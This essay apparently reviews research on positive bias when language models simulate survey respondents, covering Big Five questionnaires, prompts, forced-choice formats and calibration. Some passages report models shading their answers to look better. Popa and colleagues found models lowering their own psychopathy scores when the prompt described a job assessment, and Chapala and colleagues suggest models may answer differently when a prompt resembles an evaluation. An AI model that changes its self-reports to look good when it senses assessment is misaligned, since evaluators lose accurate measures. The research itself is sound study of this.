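The spread of scores matters too. An average can fall because every character became slightly less conscientious, or because some became careless while the rest stayed the same. The second outcome would be much more like a real population. Bai and colleagues developed a test of how easily a clustering algorithm can tell characters apart, but they used it to compare short and long profiles and did not apply it to the anti-alignment prompt.

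An opposite instruction would test more directly whether DeepSeek is answering honestly or just following the prompt. It would tell the model not to appear flawed or overly negative and to choose the true option even if it is neutral or positive. If the model were reading the profile honestly, it should give about the same scores under both versions. If the opposite instruction raised the scores as much as the original lowered them, the original would mostly be measuring how readily DeepSeek follows cues about which answers are wanted.

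Even a strong effect would not confirm the theory behind the name, that alignment training caused the bias. A model that had learned a rosy view of people from its pre-training text would also answer more negatively when told to. The weak effect does not refute the theory either, because the flattering profiles were still in the prompt.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Bai and colleagues give no margin of error, but it can be roughly estimated. If the 600 characters differed as much as real people do, their percentile scores would have a standard deviation of about 29. The average of 600 such scores would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. The falls of 5 to 7 points in the three flattering traits are well above that. The 2-point rise in openness could easily be chance, and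 the 3-point rise in extraversion is less certain than the falls.

The true error may be smaller, because the same profiles were used both times, or larger, because the root-mean-square distance gives small age groups as much weight as large ones.

The narrowness of the test is a bigger concern than statistical error. The result comes from one wording of the prompt and one DeepSeek model, released in December 2024. There was also no control prompt with an extra instruction unrelated to flattery. The model's answers were sensitive to wording, as it had picked some at random until the prompt required a reason for each choice. Any added sentence that makes the model answer more carefully could therefore have produced some of the change attributed to anti-alignment.

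Presenting the items in batches of 20 may also have affected the result. GPT-4 gave its most flattering answers in this format, so the standard condition may have had an unusually large bias for the prompt to reduce. With one item per prompt, there might have been less bias to correct, or the same instruction might have pushed the scores below the human average.

The source of the human baseline is unclear. In different places, Bai and colleagues attribute the human data to Johnson's 2014 dataset, to Donnellan and Lucas, and to a study comparing Asian international and Euro-American groups. The source matters because Donnellan and Lucas report T scores, whereas the characters' scores are probably percentiles. The appendices show the characters' trait profiles but do not name a unit either. In Johnson's *IPIP-NEO Narrative Report*, the standard text that accompanies scores on this questionnaire,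 a score of 60 means a higher level than 60 per cent of people of the same sex and age.

This possible mismatch barely affects the ranking of the four conditions. If the scores are age-adjusted percentiles, a realistic population would average about 50 on every trait at every age. The British averages that Donnellan and Lucas found for ages 16 to 69 are only about 4.5 in total distance from a flat line at 50. Even the literary characters, at 23.75, are much further away.

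The mismatch weakens the claims about ageing more. Bai and colleagues praise the novelist's characters for plausible changes in neuroticism with age, and the literary characters for curves that closely follow the human ones. But age-adjusted scores should show almost no trend with age in a realistic population. Neuroticism would be a weak test even without that problem, since Donnellan and Lucas found that it fell slightly with age in Britain and rose slightly in Germany, so a gentle slope in either direction would match some human data.

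### Writing different people

Bai and colleagues got larger improvements by changing the profiles. In the narrative condition, they told DeepSeek it was an accomplished novelist and asked for an original story of at least 2,000 words about each person. The story needed a beginning, development, climax and resolution, with dialogue and vivid settings. They also told DeepSeek that "this is not a mere character sketch" and asked for a living character with memories, goals, fears, relationships and a consistent inner life.

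In the novelist condition, the total distance fell to 51.21, 27 per cent below the standard condition. Most of the gain came from neuroticism, where the distance dropped from 32 to 10, and openness, where it dropped from 29 to 12. The distance for agreeableness was 27.55, only slightly below the 29.16 reached with the anti-alignment prompt. The anti-alignment prompt, with its one added instruction, achieved about three quarters of the novelist condition's gain on agreeableness and over 60 per cent of its gain on conscientiousness, but only a quarter of its gain on neuroticism.

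Extraversion got much worse, with its distance growing from 21.05 to 30.80, the largest for any trait in that condition. Bai and colleagues nevertheless write that the method "significantly corrected" it. As with the anti-alignment prompt, the curve may have become less steep while moving further from the human one. Characters with a rich inner life may also come across as withdrawn, but we can't tell from the totals whether that happened.

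The novelist prompt changed the content of the text as well as its level of detail, so the extra detail that Bai and colleagues credit may not explain the result. The prompt asked for fears, and a story with a climax needs something to go wrong. A character with fears and a crisis will agree more often with "I worry about things", whatever the text's length. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare a 2,000-word story about a contented person with a 100-word profile that mentions two fears and a recent failure. If the short profile did as well on neuroticism, length would not be the reason.

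For the last condition, Bai and colleagues had DeepSeek fill in the questionnaire as each of 600 literary characters from Wikidata, a free, volunteer-run database of structured facts. The total distance fell to 23.75, a third of the original, and the distance was smaller for every trait than in the standard condition. If the scores are read as percentiles, the largest remaining gaps, for extraversion and agreeableness, are about a third of a standard deviation.

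This result is impressive but difficult to interpret. Fiction has more murderers, schemers, tortured heroes and saints than ordinary life. These extremes can cancel out, so the characters' average can be close to the human average even if few of them resemble anyone who would answer a survey. Comparing the full distributions, not just the averages, could detect this. Placing a character on the curve also requires an age, which novels often leave vague.

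The condition may not have used the most detailed profiles. A Wikidata entry typically lists facts such as a character's creator, relatives and occupation, and is much shorter than a 2,000-word story. But DeepSeek's training data probably includes a lot of text about famous characters, so a name may be enough for the model to draw on the novel and what critics wrote about it. If so, the useful detail comes from the training data, and the method would not work for an unknown person with an equally short profile.

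### Is a detailed profile all that is needed?

Bai and colleagues conclude in their paper's subtitle that a "More Detailed and Realistic Persona Profile Is All You Need". They call the fall in distance across their four conditions, from 70.25 to 63.45, 51.21 and 23.75, a scaling law for profile detail and realism. In machine learning, a scaling law is usually a fitted formula relating a measured quantity, such as the amount of training data, to a model's error. Bai and colleagues put four conditions in order but did not measure detail or realism. The first drop followed the addition of the anti-alignment prompt, which left the profiles unchanged, so better profiles cannot explain it.

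Their experiments on single characters do show a benefit from detail. They took five model-written profiles, shortened each to about a line, and had DeepSeek complete the questionnaire 300 times with each version. With the full profiles, scores varied less from run to run. A clustering algorithm also sorted the answers by character more accurately, with agreement rising from 0.73 to 0.98 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

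Much of that rise came from one pair, whose agreement went from 0.08 to 0.92. The short version of one profile was "You are a 23-year-old woman", and the other described a 21-year-old woman early in her career. DeepSeek could hardly have distinguished them from these descriptions, and a realistic simulation should not have done so. The full profiles described two different people, and their scores differed. Detail therefore makes a character steadier and more distinct, but the character can still be much too nice.

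Bai and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to doubt that detail alone can correct a population. They treat a detailed profile as a random draw from all the people who would fit a short one. Let θ be a trait score, s the short profile and d a detailed profile that the model draws from it. If the model is consistent, then:

average over all d of E[θ | d] = E[θ | s]

E[θ | d] is the expected score of someone with profile d. The equation means that filling in details changes the score we expect from each person but not the group's average. Some 39-year-old divorced women turn out anxious and others calm, but their average score matches the model's original prediction for such women. If that prediction was too flattering, having the same model invent more details will not correct it.

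The average can still change if the new prompt leads the model to create a different kind of person, as asking for fears and a climax might. It can also change if the profiles contain information from outside the model, or if the model is inconsistent and drifts in some direction as it writes.

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* found that profiles of simulated people became more positive as models supplied more of the detail. One example persona, Sofia, is a "driven and goal-oriented" woman who often takes the initiative at work, though nothing in a list of ages and genders implies those traits. The paper also used the personas to answer questions such as whether they would vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The more of a persona the model had written, the more skewed the simulated opinions and preferences were.

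The GLM-4 study shows how positive bias can compound. After the questionnaire, Bai and colleagues gave the model each character's trait scores and asked for a deeper profile. The model described one character, a divorced state employee, as "a beacon of confidence and capability", ready to face the world with a smile. A second questionnaire based on that profile would test a character already made more positive by the flattering answers to the first.

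More model-written detail does not always increase bias. *DeepPersona* built personas with hundreds of attributes and about a megabyte of text each, roughly the length of two novels. In simulated social surveys, these personas narrowed the gap to real people's answers by 32 per cent, though the test did not cover Big Five scores.

The disagreement may come from how each method chooses its details. *DeepPersona* draws attributes step by step from a large taxonomy, a structured list of things that can be true of a person. A model that has to write about whatever attribute comes up has less freedom to default to its usual character, a resilient professional. If so, the result depends on who or what selects the facts, and a longer profile helps only when the selection is good. The literary characters also fit this explanation, since human authors chose their faults.

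Bai and colleagues come close to the same view in an appendix. They ran the questionnaire 300 times with no profile and found that DeepSeek has its own personality baseline, with low neuroticism. Rich details about a real person leave the model less room to fall back on this baseline. Synthetic profiles, they write, create a "double bias", because the model's preferences shape first the profile and then the answers. They recommend relying more on real human data or on tightly constrained synthetic profiles. This advice is sensible, but much narrower than the claim in the subtitle.

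The population tests had no condition that would show how much of the double bias came from the profiles and how much from the answering stage. Bai and colleagues could have given DeepSeek the 600 bare census records and had it answer the questionnaire directly. If those scores were about as flattering as the standard ones, the profiles would add little bias, and improving the questionnaire prompt would be worthwhile. If the scores were much closer to the human curves, most of the bias would come from the profiles, and no instruction at the answering stage could be expected to remove it.

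*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* follows something like the appendix's advice. It has a model write narrative personas from people's long-term social media data and filters out the poor ones. It then uses importance sampling, which picks personas with unequal probabilities so that the final set matches a human distribution, such as that of the Big Five traits. This can balance an overly agreeable collection by picking its few disagreeable personas more often.

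The match on the Big Five then results from the method, so it isn't evidence that the simulation is realistic. Reweighting also depends on having enough suitable profiles. If only five of 600 characters were anxious, but a fifth of real people were, those five would have to represent 120 people.

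## Do other instructions do better, and where does prompting stop working?

Models give less flattering answers when they predict what someone would say than when they answer as that person. Requests for honesty have worked less well, and in one model they made the answers more flattering. None of the studies compares these instructions with the anti-alignment prompt on the same test, so they cannot be ranked. The best comparisons are also based on survey questions about politics and values, where the desirable answer is tolerant or generous, rather than on personality questions, where it is calm or tidy.

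### Rewording a political survey

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested several prompts on simulated American voters. They created 5,441 profiles from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Each profile gave a person's race, age, gender, ideology, party and church attendance, and described how much they followed and discussed politics. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini then answered ten questions as each person, on topics such as refugees, gay marriage and health insurance. The models answered each question in a new session.

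The baseline prompt used the survey's own wording. A reformulated version asked how "this respondent" would answer, and also removed loaded words from four of the ten questions or made other small changes to them. Chapala and colleagues also tested the third-person wording without those edits. A reverse-coded version asked about the opposite, such as whether climate change is unrelated to severe weather. A priming paragraph told the model that it valued logic, objectivity and evidence. A preamble like those that survey researchers use with people said there were "no correct or desirable answers" and asked for sincerity.

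They measured the distance from real answers with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. The divergence doesn't show whether simulated answers are more or less desirable than real ones, so they also measured a desirability gap. For questions whose options don't form a scale, this gap is the share of simulated people who choose the desirable option minus the share of real people who do. For graded questions, it compares the two groups' average positions on the scale.

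Suppose 60 per cent of real respondents want the government to spend more on health insurance for people who can't afford it, 10 per cent want it to spend less and 30 per cent want no change. If the simulated shares are 80, 5 and 15 per cent, the desirability gap is +0.20 and the divergence is about 0.035.

The table shows the divergence, then the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, for the nine questions with a clear desirable answer. Rows below the baseline show changes from it, so negative numbers are improvements. An asterisk means the 95 per cent interval across questions excludes zero.

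| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.172 / 0.314 | 0.141 / 0.178 | 0.078 / 0.198 |
| Third person only | −0.039* / −0.064* | +0.028 / +0.029 | −0.017 / −0.043* |
| Third person and other edits | −0.026 / −0.065* | +0.005 / +0.043 | −0.019 / −0.050 |
| Reverse-coded (six questions, own baseline) | +0.026 / +0.012 | +0.121 / +0.157 | +0.146 / +0.114 |
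| Logic paragraph | +0.009 / −0.051 | +0.015 / −0.018 | +0.042* / +0.042* |
| Sincerity preamble | −0.003 / −0.043 | +0.007 / +0.020 | +0.043* / +0.065* |

The third-person wording worked best. It alone narrowed the gap by about a fifth in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, and adding the other edits did not consistently narrow it further. It did not help Llama 3.1 70B, which chose the desirable answer more often than people on some questions and less often on others. On gay marriage, for example, the model already chose "favor" less often than people did, and the reformulated question widened the difference.

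Reverse-coding had looked promising because reversing every item roughly halved GPT-4's shift in Salecha and colleagues' experiment. But political questions are hard to reverse without changing their subject. The original question on gender roles described a man who works and a woman who looks after the home, while the reversed one described a couple who share both jobs. Someone could approve of both arrangements. All three models did much worse on the reversed version.

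The sincerity preamble made GPT-4.1 mini's gap a third wider. Chapala and colleagues suggest that talk of honesty and judgement may make the prompt look more like an evaluation, though they did not test this. The preamble contains the anti-alignment prompt's request for honesty but not its hint that negative answers are welcome. If GPT-4.1 mini's response is typical, the hint probably produced most of the effect in Bai and colleagues' experiment. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), an instructed-faking study of simulated people, uses a request for honesty only as its control condition.

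On all nine questions, the desirable answer was also the more left-wing one, so the third-person wording may have made the simulated voters' answers less progressive rather than reduced their bias toward desirable answers. The question on drug addiction is a cleaner test because it divides left and right only weakly. GPT-4.1 mini's gap on that question fell from 0.301 to 0.239, so at least part of the improvement is probably unrelated to ideology.

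The benefit also depends on the question. With GPT-4.1 mini, the reformulated version reduced both the divergence and a positive gap on four of eight questions, and these were the same four in the 2020 and 2024 surveys. On health insurance, it increased both. In a separate survey of the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, only two of ten questions improved on both measures in all three countries.

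### A small lean towards the kinder answer

*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (August 2026) covers more models and more kinds of prompt. It uses survey questions about values rather than personality items, so its results do not directly measure the Big Five. The researchers selected 406 questions from two US surveys, the World Values Survey, and an international study of risky choices. Each question belongs to one of six categories, including social desirability, harm aversion, and prosociality (willingness to help others). The models answered as people whose profiles came from real respondents.

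The first measure, called Benevolence Tendency Bias, is the shift in a whole group's answers. The options run from least to most benevolent, and option *i* of *N* gets the weight *i*/*N*, so the weights for four options are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose 10, 20, 40 and 30 per cent of real people choose the four options, while the simulated shares are 5, 15, 40 and 40 per cent:

people: 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.725

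model: 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.7875

The bias is the difference, +0.0625. If a quarter of the simulated people moved up by one option, they would produce a shift of that size.

The other measure, the Benevolence Win Rate, compares individual answers. The model scores 1 if its answer is more benevolent than the real person's, 0.5 if the two are equal and 0 if it is less. The rate is the average of these scores, so three wins, five ties and two losses give (3 + 2.5) / 10 = 0.55. A rate of 0.5 means no overall lean towards more or less benevolent answers.

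The average shift was 0.059 for social desirability and 0.066 for harm aversion, close to the shift in the example. The win rates were 0.565 and 0.569. These effects are modest, and the other four categories had smaller ones or none. The text gives the number of models as 18, but the results table lists 23. Averaging all 23 rows gives 0.062 and 0.068, so the discrepancy barely affects the size of the bias. Every model in the table leans towards social desirability, and all but Grok 4.1 Fast lean towards harm aversion.

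### Predicting, reasoning and reconsidering

Changing the model's role reduced the positive bias but never eliminated it. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 mini answered as themselves, then as a described person, and then predicted which option that person would choose. The bias was largest when they answered as themselves, smaller when they played the person and smallest when they predicted the person's answer.

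The difference between playing and predicting is the more informative one, because a described person's answer should be the same whether the model plays that person or predicts the answer. A model that answers as itself has no particular reason to match the average respondent. The result agrees with Chapala and colleagues' finding that third-person questions help, and together the two studies make prediction the best-supported instruction so far.

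It is less clear why prediction helps. Chapala and colleagues suggest that the third person may make a question look less like a test of the model, or may discourage the model from agreeing with whatever the user seems to think. It may also turn the task from acting into forecasting. Changing the grammatical person alone is probably not enough. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had models perform scenes as fictional characters, and the quality was almost the same with "You are the character of" as with "You are playing the role of", both of which call for a performance rather than a prediction.

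Turning on reasoning, so that the model works through a problem before answering, also reduced benevolence bias in GLM-5, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, although most categories kept a small positive bias. In Chapala and colleagues' experiment, the paragraph about logic asked for careful thought, but the model still had to reply with a single number. That may be why the paragraph failed even though reasoning helped.

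In another test, the researchers repeated each answer back to the model and let it revise after asking, "Does this truly reflect this person's background, or your own preference?" The three models from the role test moved towards the human average, and Qwen3-32B mostly withdrew its most benevolent answers. The researchers conclude that models can recognise their own bias but only partly correct it.

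The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. An answer at the top of the scale can only move down, so even random revisions would mostly affect the most benevolent answers. The question also implies that the model's own preferences influenced its answer. A fair control would ask the model to check its answer without suggesting what might be wrong with it.

The baseline for these tests is also uncertain. DeepSeek V4 Flash reportedly kept a win rate above 0.5 in every category after reconsidering. But in the main table, where it had no chance to reconsider, its win rate was already below 0.5 in two categories, including prosociality (0.480). The prompt tests must have used different questions or settings, so combining their results with the main ones is risky.

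### Can a model play someone less kind than average?

In the most demanding test, the researchers rewrote every profile to describe someone antisocial, self-interested and tolerant of harm. When the same three models answered as these people, their answers became less benevolent on questions about fairness, emotional tone and other people's motives. But on social desirability, prosociality and harm aversion, the antisocial characters never scored below the human average, and some scored slightly higher than the original characters.

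This suggests a narrowed range as well as a shifted average. Suppose people average 0.70 for harm aversion and the most callous group averages 0.45. If a model adds 0.07 to everyone's score, that group scores 0.52, still far below the average person, and a researcher can correct this by subtracting 0.07. But if the model's callous characters score 0.72, subtracting 0.07 fixes the population's average and leaves those characters at 0.65, so the population still lacks its most callous members.

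The researchers go further and say that aligned models have lost some of their ability to imitate such people. Their own main results for prosociality count against this as a general claim. With ordinary profiles and no antisocial instruction, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 3 27B had win rates of 0.382 and 0.440, so both gave less prosocial answers than real people. The claim is better supported for social desirability, where no model fell below the human average in any test.

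A simpler explanation is that the antisocial profiles were too weak. The paper does not include them, so readers cannot judge how clearly they described a callous person. Even a vivid description might not determine the answer to a survey question. A selfish person may support generous public spending they expect to benefit from, and a manipulative person has good reason to give socially desirable answers. These objections are weaker for harm aversion, because the profiles included tolerance of harm.

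The researchers could have checked the profiles by having the models complete a personality questionnaire as the same characters. If the characters scored low on agreeableness but still gave kind answers to the survey, weak descriptions would not explain the kindness. Other studies have done something close to the questionnaire step. Tosato and colleagues included a persona based on the psychiatric criteria for antisocial personality disorder, which lowered the models' scores on desirable traits and raised them on undesirable ones, so a clear enough description can produce an unflattering self-report.

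### Anxious characters are easier than unkind ones

A one-sentence instruction can be enough. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova gave six older models a 50-item questionnaire after a prompt such as "You have Low Agreeableness." Each model completed the questionnaire 100 times per instruction. The table shows the average scores on a 1-to-5 scale and the share of low-agreeableness runs in which the model did not agree with the item "Insult people".

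| Model | Told it has low agreeableness | Did not agree with "Insult people" | Told it has high neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.21 | 1% | 4.98 |
| Gemma 2 | 1.33 | 100% | 4.98 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.83 | at most 53% | 4.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 2.14 | 95% | 4.97 |
| Mistral NeMo | 2.16 | 77% | 4.74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.39 | 99% | 3.86 |

Five of the six models scored far below the human average for agreeableness, which is around 3.7 on comparable scales. Yet three of those five, Gemma 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Mistral NeMo, usually did not agree that they insult people. Gemma 2's average of 1.33 means its other nine answers were almost as disagreeable as the scale allows. It described a character who cares little about others but does not insult them, a difference that the overall score doesn't show.

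Kao and Volkova conclude that models tend to fall back on pleasant and emotionally stable answers. Their scores support this for agreeableness but not for neuroticism. On average, the models ended 1.0 point short of the lowest possible agreeableness and only 0.15 points short of the highest. For neuroticism, they ended 0.35 points short of the anxious extreme and 0.53 points short of the calm one. The word "low" may be part of the difficulty, because the models fell further short of the low extreme than of the high one on all five traits.

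*The Personality Trap* found a similar difference between anxiety and hostility. The researchers changed some of the answers that 826 simulated people gave to the EPQR-A, a personality questionnaire, to produce the highest possible score for neuroticism or psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Five models wrote personas based on these answers and then completed the questionnaire again in character. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B scored 5.9 to 6.0 out of 6 for neuroticism but only 4.5 to 5.5 for psychoticism. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 3B scored about 4 for neuroticism and about 3 for psychoticism.

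All these psychoticism scores are still far above the simulated people's average of 0.85 before the change. The questionnaire may also explain part of the shortfall, since its psychoticism items are much less consistent with one another than its neuroticism items. The retest was also fairly easy, because the written personas often repeated questionnaire statements almost word for word.

These results show that models can play very anxious people when the description calls for it, so the low neuroticism of GLM-4's and DeepSeek's simulated populations is a default, not a limit on what models can do. Most models will also rate a character as disagreeable if the prompt names the trait, but some avoid particular hostile statements, and the trait may not carry over to questions that never mention it.

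Yi and colleagues tested longer performances, in which the character has to act. They gave models a profile and a scene for each of 800 fictional characters, from moral heroes to villains, and another model deducted points for behaviour that did not fit the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for heroes and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not outright malicious.

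Weak descriptions probably do not explain these failures, because the profiles used words such as "cruel" and "manipulative". The failures do not look like excessive kindness either. In one scene, two scheming rulers were supposed to outwit each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats. The model seems to have had more trouble with deceit and strategy than with hostility.

Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, but their figures fit this only loosely. Among the villains, characters described as loyal lost more points on average than those described as cruel (3.74 against 3.33), though there were only 23 loyal villains. Villains may also be harder to write well. The scores come from an AI rater, which may share some weaknesses with the models playing the characters. The study is good evidence that models play selfish characters less faithfully, but it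 does not show that models make these characters too agreeable on a questionnaire.

### How much depends on the exact words

Small changes in wording can shift a score unintentionally. Tosato and colleagues reordered the questionnaire items and also prepared 100 paraphrases of each one. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a typical standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale for the same item. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. In the four models with more than 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering alone.

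Large models may seem steadier than small ones partly because their scores were more extreme, and a score near the end of the scale has little room to vary. Items rewritten to suit language models were no more stable than the originals.

Reasoning made the answers less repeatable in most of the models tested, including two Claude models. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time, which leads it to a different answer. Reasoning also reduced the benevolence bias. Both effects can occur together because the average answer can move closer to people's answers while individual answers vary more. A researcher who turns on reasoning to reduce bias will therefore need more runs to get a stable average.

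Averaging over many items and characters removes most random variation, but not a shift that affects every answer in the same direction, which an instruction at the top of the prompt can cause. The anti-alignment prompt moved average scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 human standard deviations, probably less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. An accidental effect of its phrasing could account for much of a change that small.

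Chapala and colleagues' results are open to the same doubt. They wrote only one version of each instruction, so they cannot separate the effect of asking for sincerity from the effect of their particular preamble. Testing several paraphrases of each instruction would show whether its effect depends on the wording.

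## Can a different question format or a correction to the scores remove the bias?

An instruction to be candid works only if the model follows it. Researchers have tried two remedies that need no such instruction. Matched forced choice makes the respondent pick between equally flattering statements, and contrastive calibration adjusts the answer probabilities afterwards. In separate tests, each greatly reduced positive bias. However, forced choice may hide a general tendency to give flattering answers instead of removing it, and calibration has so far corrected averages on questions about values, not personality.

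### Two equally flattering statements

On a rating scale, a respondent can agree with every admirable statement. Someone who wants to impress can give the top rating to both "I keep my promises", which measures conscientiousness, and "I comfort people who are upset", which measures agreeableness, and both trait scores rise. In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent has to choose which statement describes them better. If people admire both equally, neither answer looks better than the other. The format needs pairs matched in this way, because the flattering answer would be obvious if the choice were between "I keep my promises" and "I hold grudges".

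The psychologist Bo Zhang, quoted by the University of Illinois, says matching also makes faking much harder for people. Zhang adds that ordinary forced choice often gives less reliable scores than ratings. A graded version, in which respondents also say how much better one statement fits, did well in samples of more than 4,000 people.

Language models can still adjust their answers to fixed-option questions when some options sound nicer than others. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, gave seven models the dark-trait questions from TRAIT, which have options of this kind. When the prompt described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre, all seven models lowered their psychopathy scores and most lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores, even though the prompt never told them to make a good impression.

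### Building and scoring the pairs

In February 2026, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji published a matched questionnaire for language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They started with 100 Big Five statements from IPIP. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each one was "for an adult person" on a scale from 1 to 9, 30 times each, and the researchers averaged the ratings. As a check, both models rated 100 personality adjectives, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings.

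The researchers dropped two statements about voting, and an optimisation program then chose 30 pairs from the other 98. The two statements in a pair had to measure different traits, and every trait had to appear equally often. Within those limits, the program minimised the largest gap between the ratings of paired statements, and no pair was more than 0.18 points apart. It paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure" (both 9.00), and "Worry about things" (2.70) with "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" (2.63). The model answered each pair on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate).

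Simply counting points would not give usable trait scores. Each pair has a fixed number of points to share out, so every respondent would have the same total and nobody could score high on all five traits. Okada and colleagues instead used item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer a trait from a pattern of answers. Each statement has a pull on the respondent:

pull = a × θ

θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and *a* is how strongly the statement reflects it, with a minus sign for reverse-keyed statements. The answer to a pair depends on the difference between the two pulls:

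comparison = (right pull − left pull) / √2

A higher value makes answers near 7 more likely. The software estimates the trait levels that best explain all 30 answers, together with the strength of each statement.

### Honest and fake-good answers

The test used 50 invented people with known Big Five levels, described by trait adjectives with qualifiers such as "very" or "a bit". Nine models played them, three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Each model answered the 30 pairs and also rated the same 60 statements separately. It did both twice, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to give "a really good impression".

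Okada and colleagues measured bias as a standardised shift:

d = average of (fake-good score − honest score) / standard deviation of those differences

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive d always means a more desirable profile. If the scores rise by 0.6 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, d is 1.5. Even a small shift therefore gives a large d if it is nearly the same for every character, unlike in Salecha and colleagues' results, which are measured in human standard deviations.

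With ratings, the fake-good instruction raised desirability on all five traits in all nine models. For most models the average d was above 0.5, the level at which the researchers advise against using the scores. The shifts were comparable to those of people told to fake. With matched pairs, the shift shrank in every model and typically fell below 0.5, often to near zero. The models that had shifted most on ratings improved most, but a few still shifted noticeably. Model size did not reliably predict the shift, since some small models hardly shifted and some large ones still did.

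Forced choice mostly preserved the intended profiles. Correlations between a character's intended and measured traits were often higher with ratings, but most were still 0.50 or above with forced-choice pairs. The comparison is slightly unfair to forced choice because it collected 30 answers, while the ratings collected 60.

Forced choice also prevents models from agreeing with everything, a habit that accounted for most of the differences between models in Meyer and colleagues' panel. That may be why *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that a forced-choice test distinguished six models better than ratings did and was less affected by temperature.

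### What matched pairs cannot detect

In all 30 of Okada and colleagues' pairs, either both statements describe the attractive end of their traits or both describe the unattractive end. This is almost unavoidable when statements are matched for desirability. But the score depends only on the difference in how strongly the two statements apply. Suppose a character is half a standard deviation above average in both agreeableness and calmness, and a positively biased model raises both to one and a half. If the two statements are equally strong, that difference is zero both before and after. This removes the exaggeration from the score, but also the real difference between an unusually good person and an average one. Statements vary in strength, so some information about the overall level remains, though probably not much.

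Chat models tend to portray people as kinder, tidier and calmer all at once, and the pairs barely detect this kind of uniform change. The near-zero shifts may therefore mean either that the models could not exaggerate or that they exaggerated every trait and the scoring cancelled it out.

Most of the reported correlations with the intended profiles could occur even if the test lost all information about a character's average level across traits. The researchers gave their characters realistic links between traits, so that kind characters also tended to be diligent and calm. With those links, a test that measured only how each trait compared with the character's own average could still reach a correlation of about 0.74.

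The models' answers may also have been flattering already in the honest condition. The shift measures how much a model's answers change when it is told to impress, so it would be small for a model that always presents an ideal self. A correlation would not reveal this bias either, because it stays the same if every character's agreeableness score is too high by the same amount. Okada and colleagues recommend giving the same pairs to people and scoring both groups with the same statistical model, which would provide the missing human baseline.

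When a model is told to change how it presents itself, the shift in its scores also partly reflects how closely it follows instructions. When Popa and colleagues told models to project "a ruthless strategic profile", most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points, far more than when the prompt only described a job that might reward ruthlessness. Similarly, telling a model to fake good probably shifts its scores more than they would shift without the instruction.

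Matching statements by desirability can fail if the situation changes what is desirable. Okada and colleagues' raters judged how desirable statements were for adults in general. Paying attention to details and enjoying thinking about things are nearly equal on that scale, but an applicant for an accounting job would rather claim the first. Models' answers do change with the situation. In Popa and colleagues' leadership scenario, which involved decisions that would hurt employees, most models described themselves as more manipulative and narcissistic.

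A new format can also reduce a directional bias by making answers less stable. *GenPT* (2026) compared a questionnaire with a projective test, which infers traits from open-ended responses. When the prompt described a job interview, changes in the questionnaire's Big Five results leaned upwards, at 0.60 on a measure where 0.50 means no lean. Changes in the projective test's results were more balanced, at 0.52 to 0.55. But those results also agreed less with the test's results under a neutral prompt, at 0.23 to 0.63, compared with 0.84 for the questionnaire.

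### Dividing out the default answer

Contrastive calibration leaves the question alone and corrects the probabilities of the answers. It comes from *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, the study that found survey answers slightly kinder than people's. The model answers each question twice, once as the described person and once with only the prompt "You are a survey respondent." The neutral answer serves as an estimate of what the model would say whoever it was playing. The correction divides by it:

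corrected P(answer) ∝ P(answer | persona) / P(answer | neutral)^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The parameter α sets the strength of the correction. When α is 0, nothing changes, and when it is 1, the formula removes the neutral preference completely.

Suppose a survey asks how important it is to help strangers. The table shows invented probabilities, in per cent, for a model playing one kind of person, along with the answers of real people of that kind. The last row uses scores of 1, 2 and 3 for the answers.

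| Answer | Neutral prompt | Persona (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not very important | 10 | 20 | 34.1 | 50.4 | 20 |
| Fairly important | 25 | 30 | 32.4 | 30.2 | 60 |
| Very important | 65 | 50 | 33.5 | 19.4 | 20 |
| Average | 2.55 | 2.30 | 1.99 | 1.69 | 2.00 |

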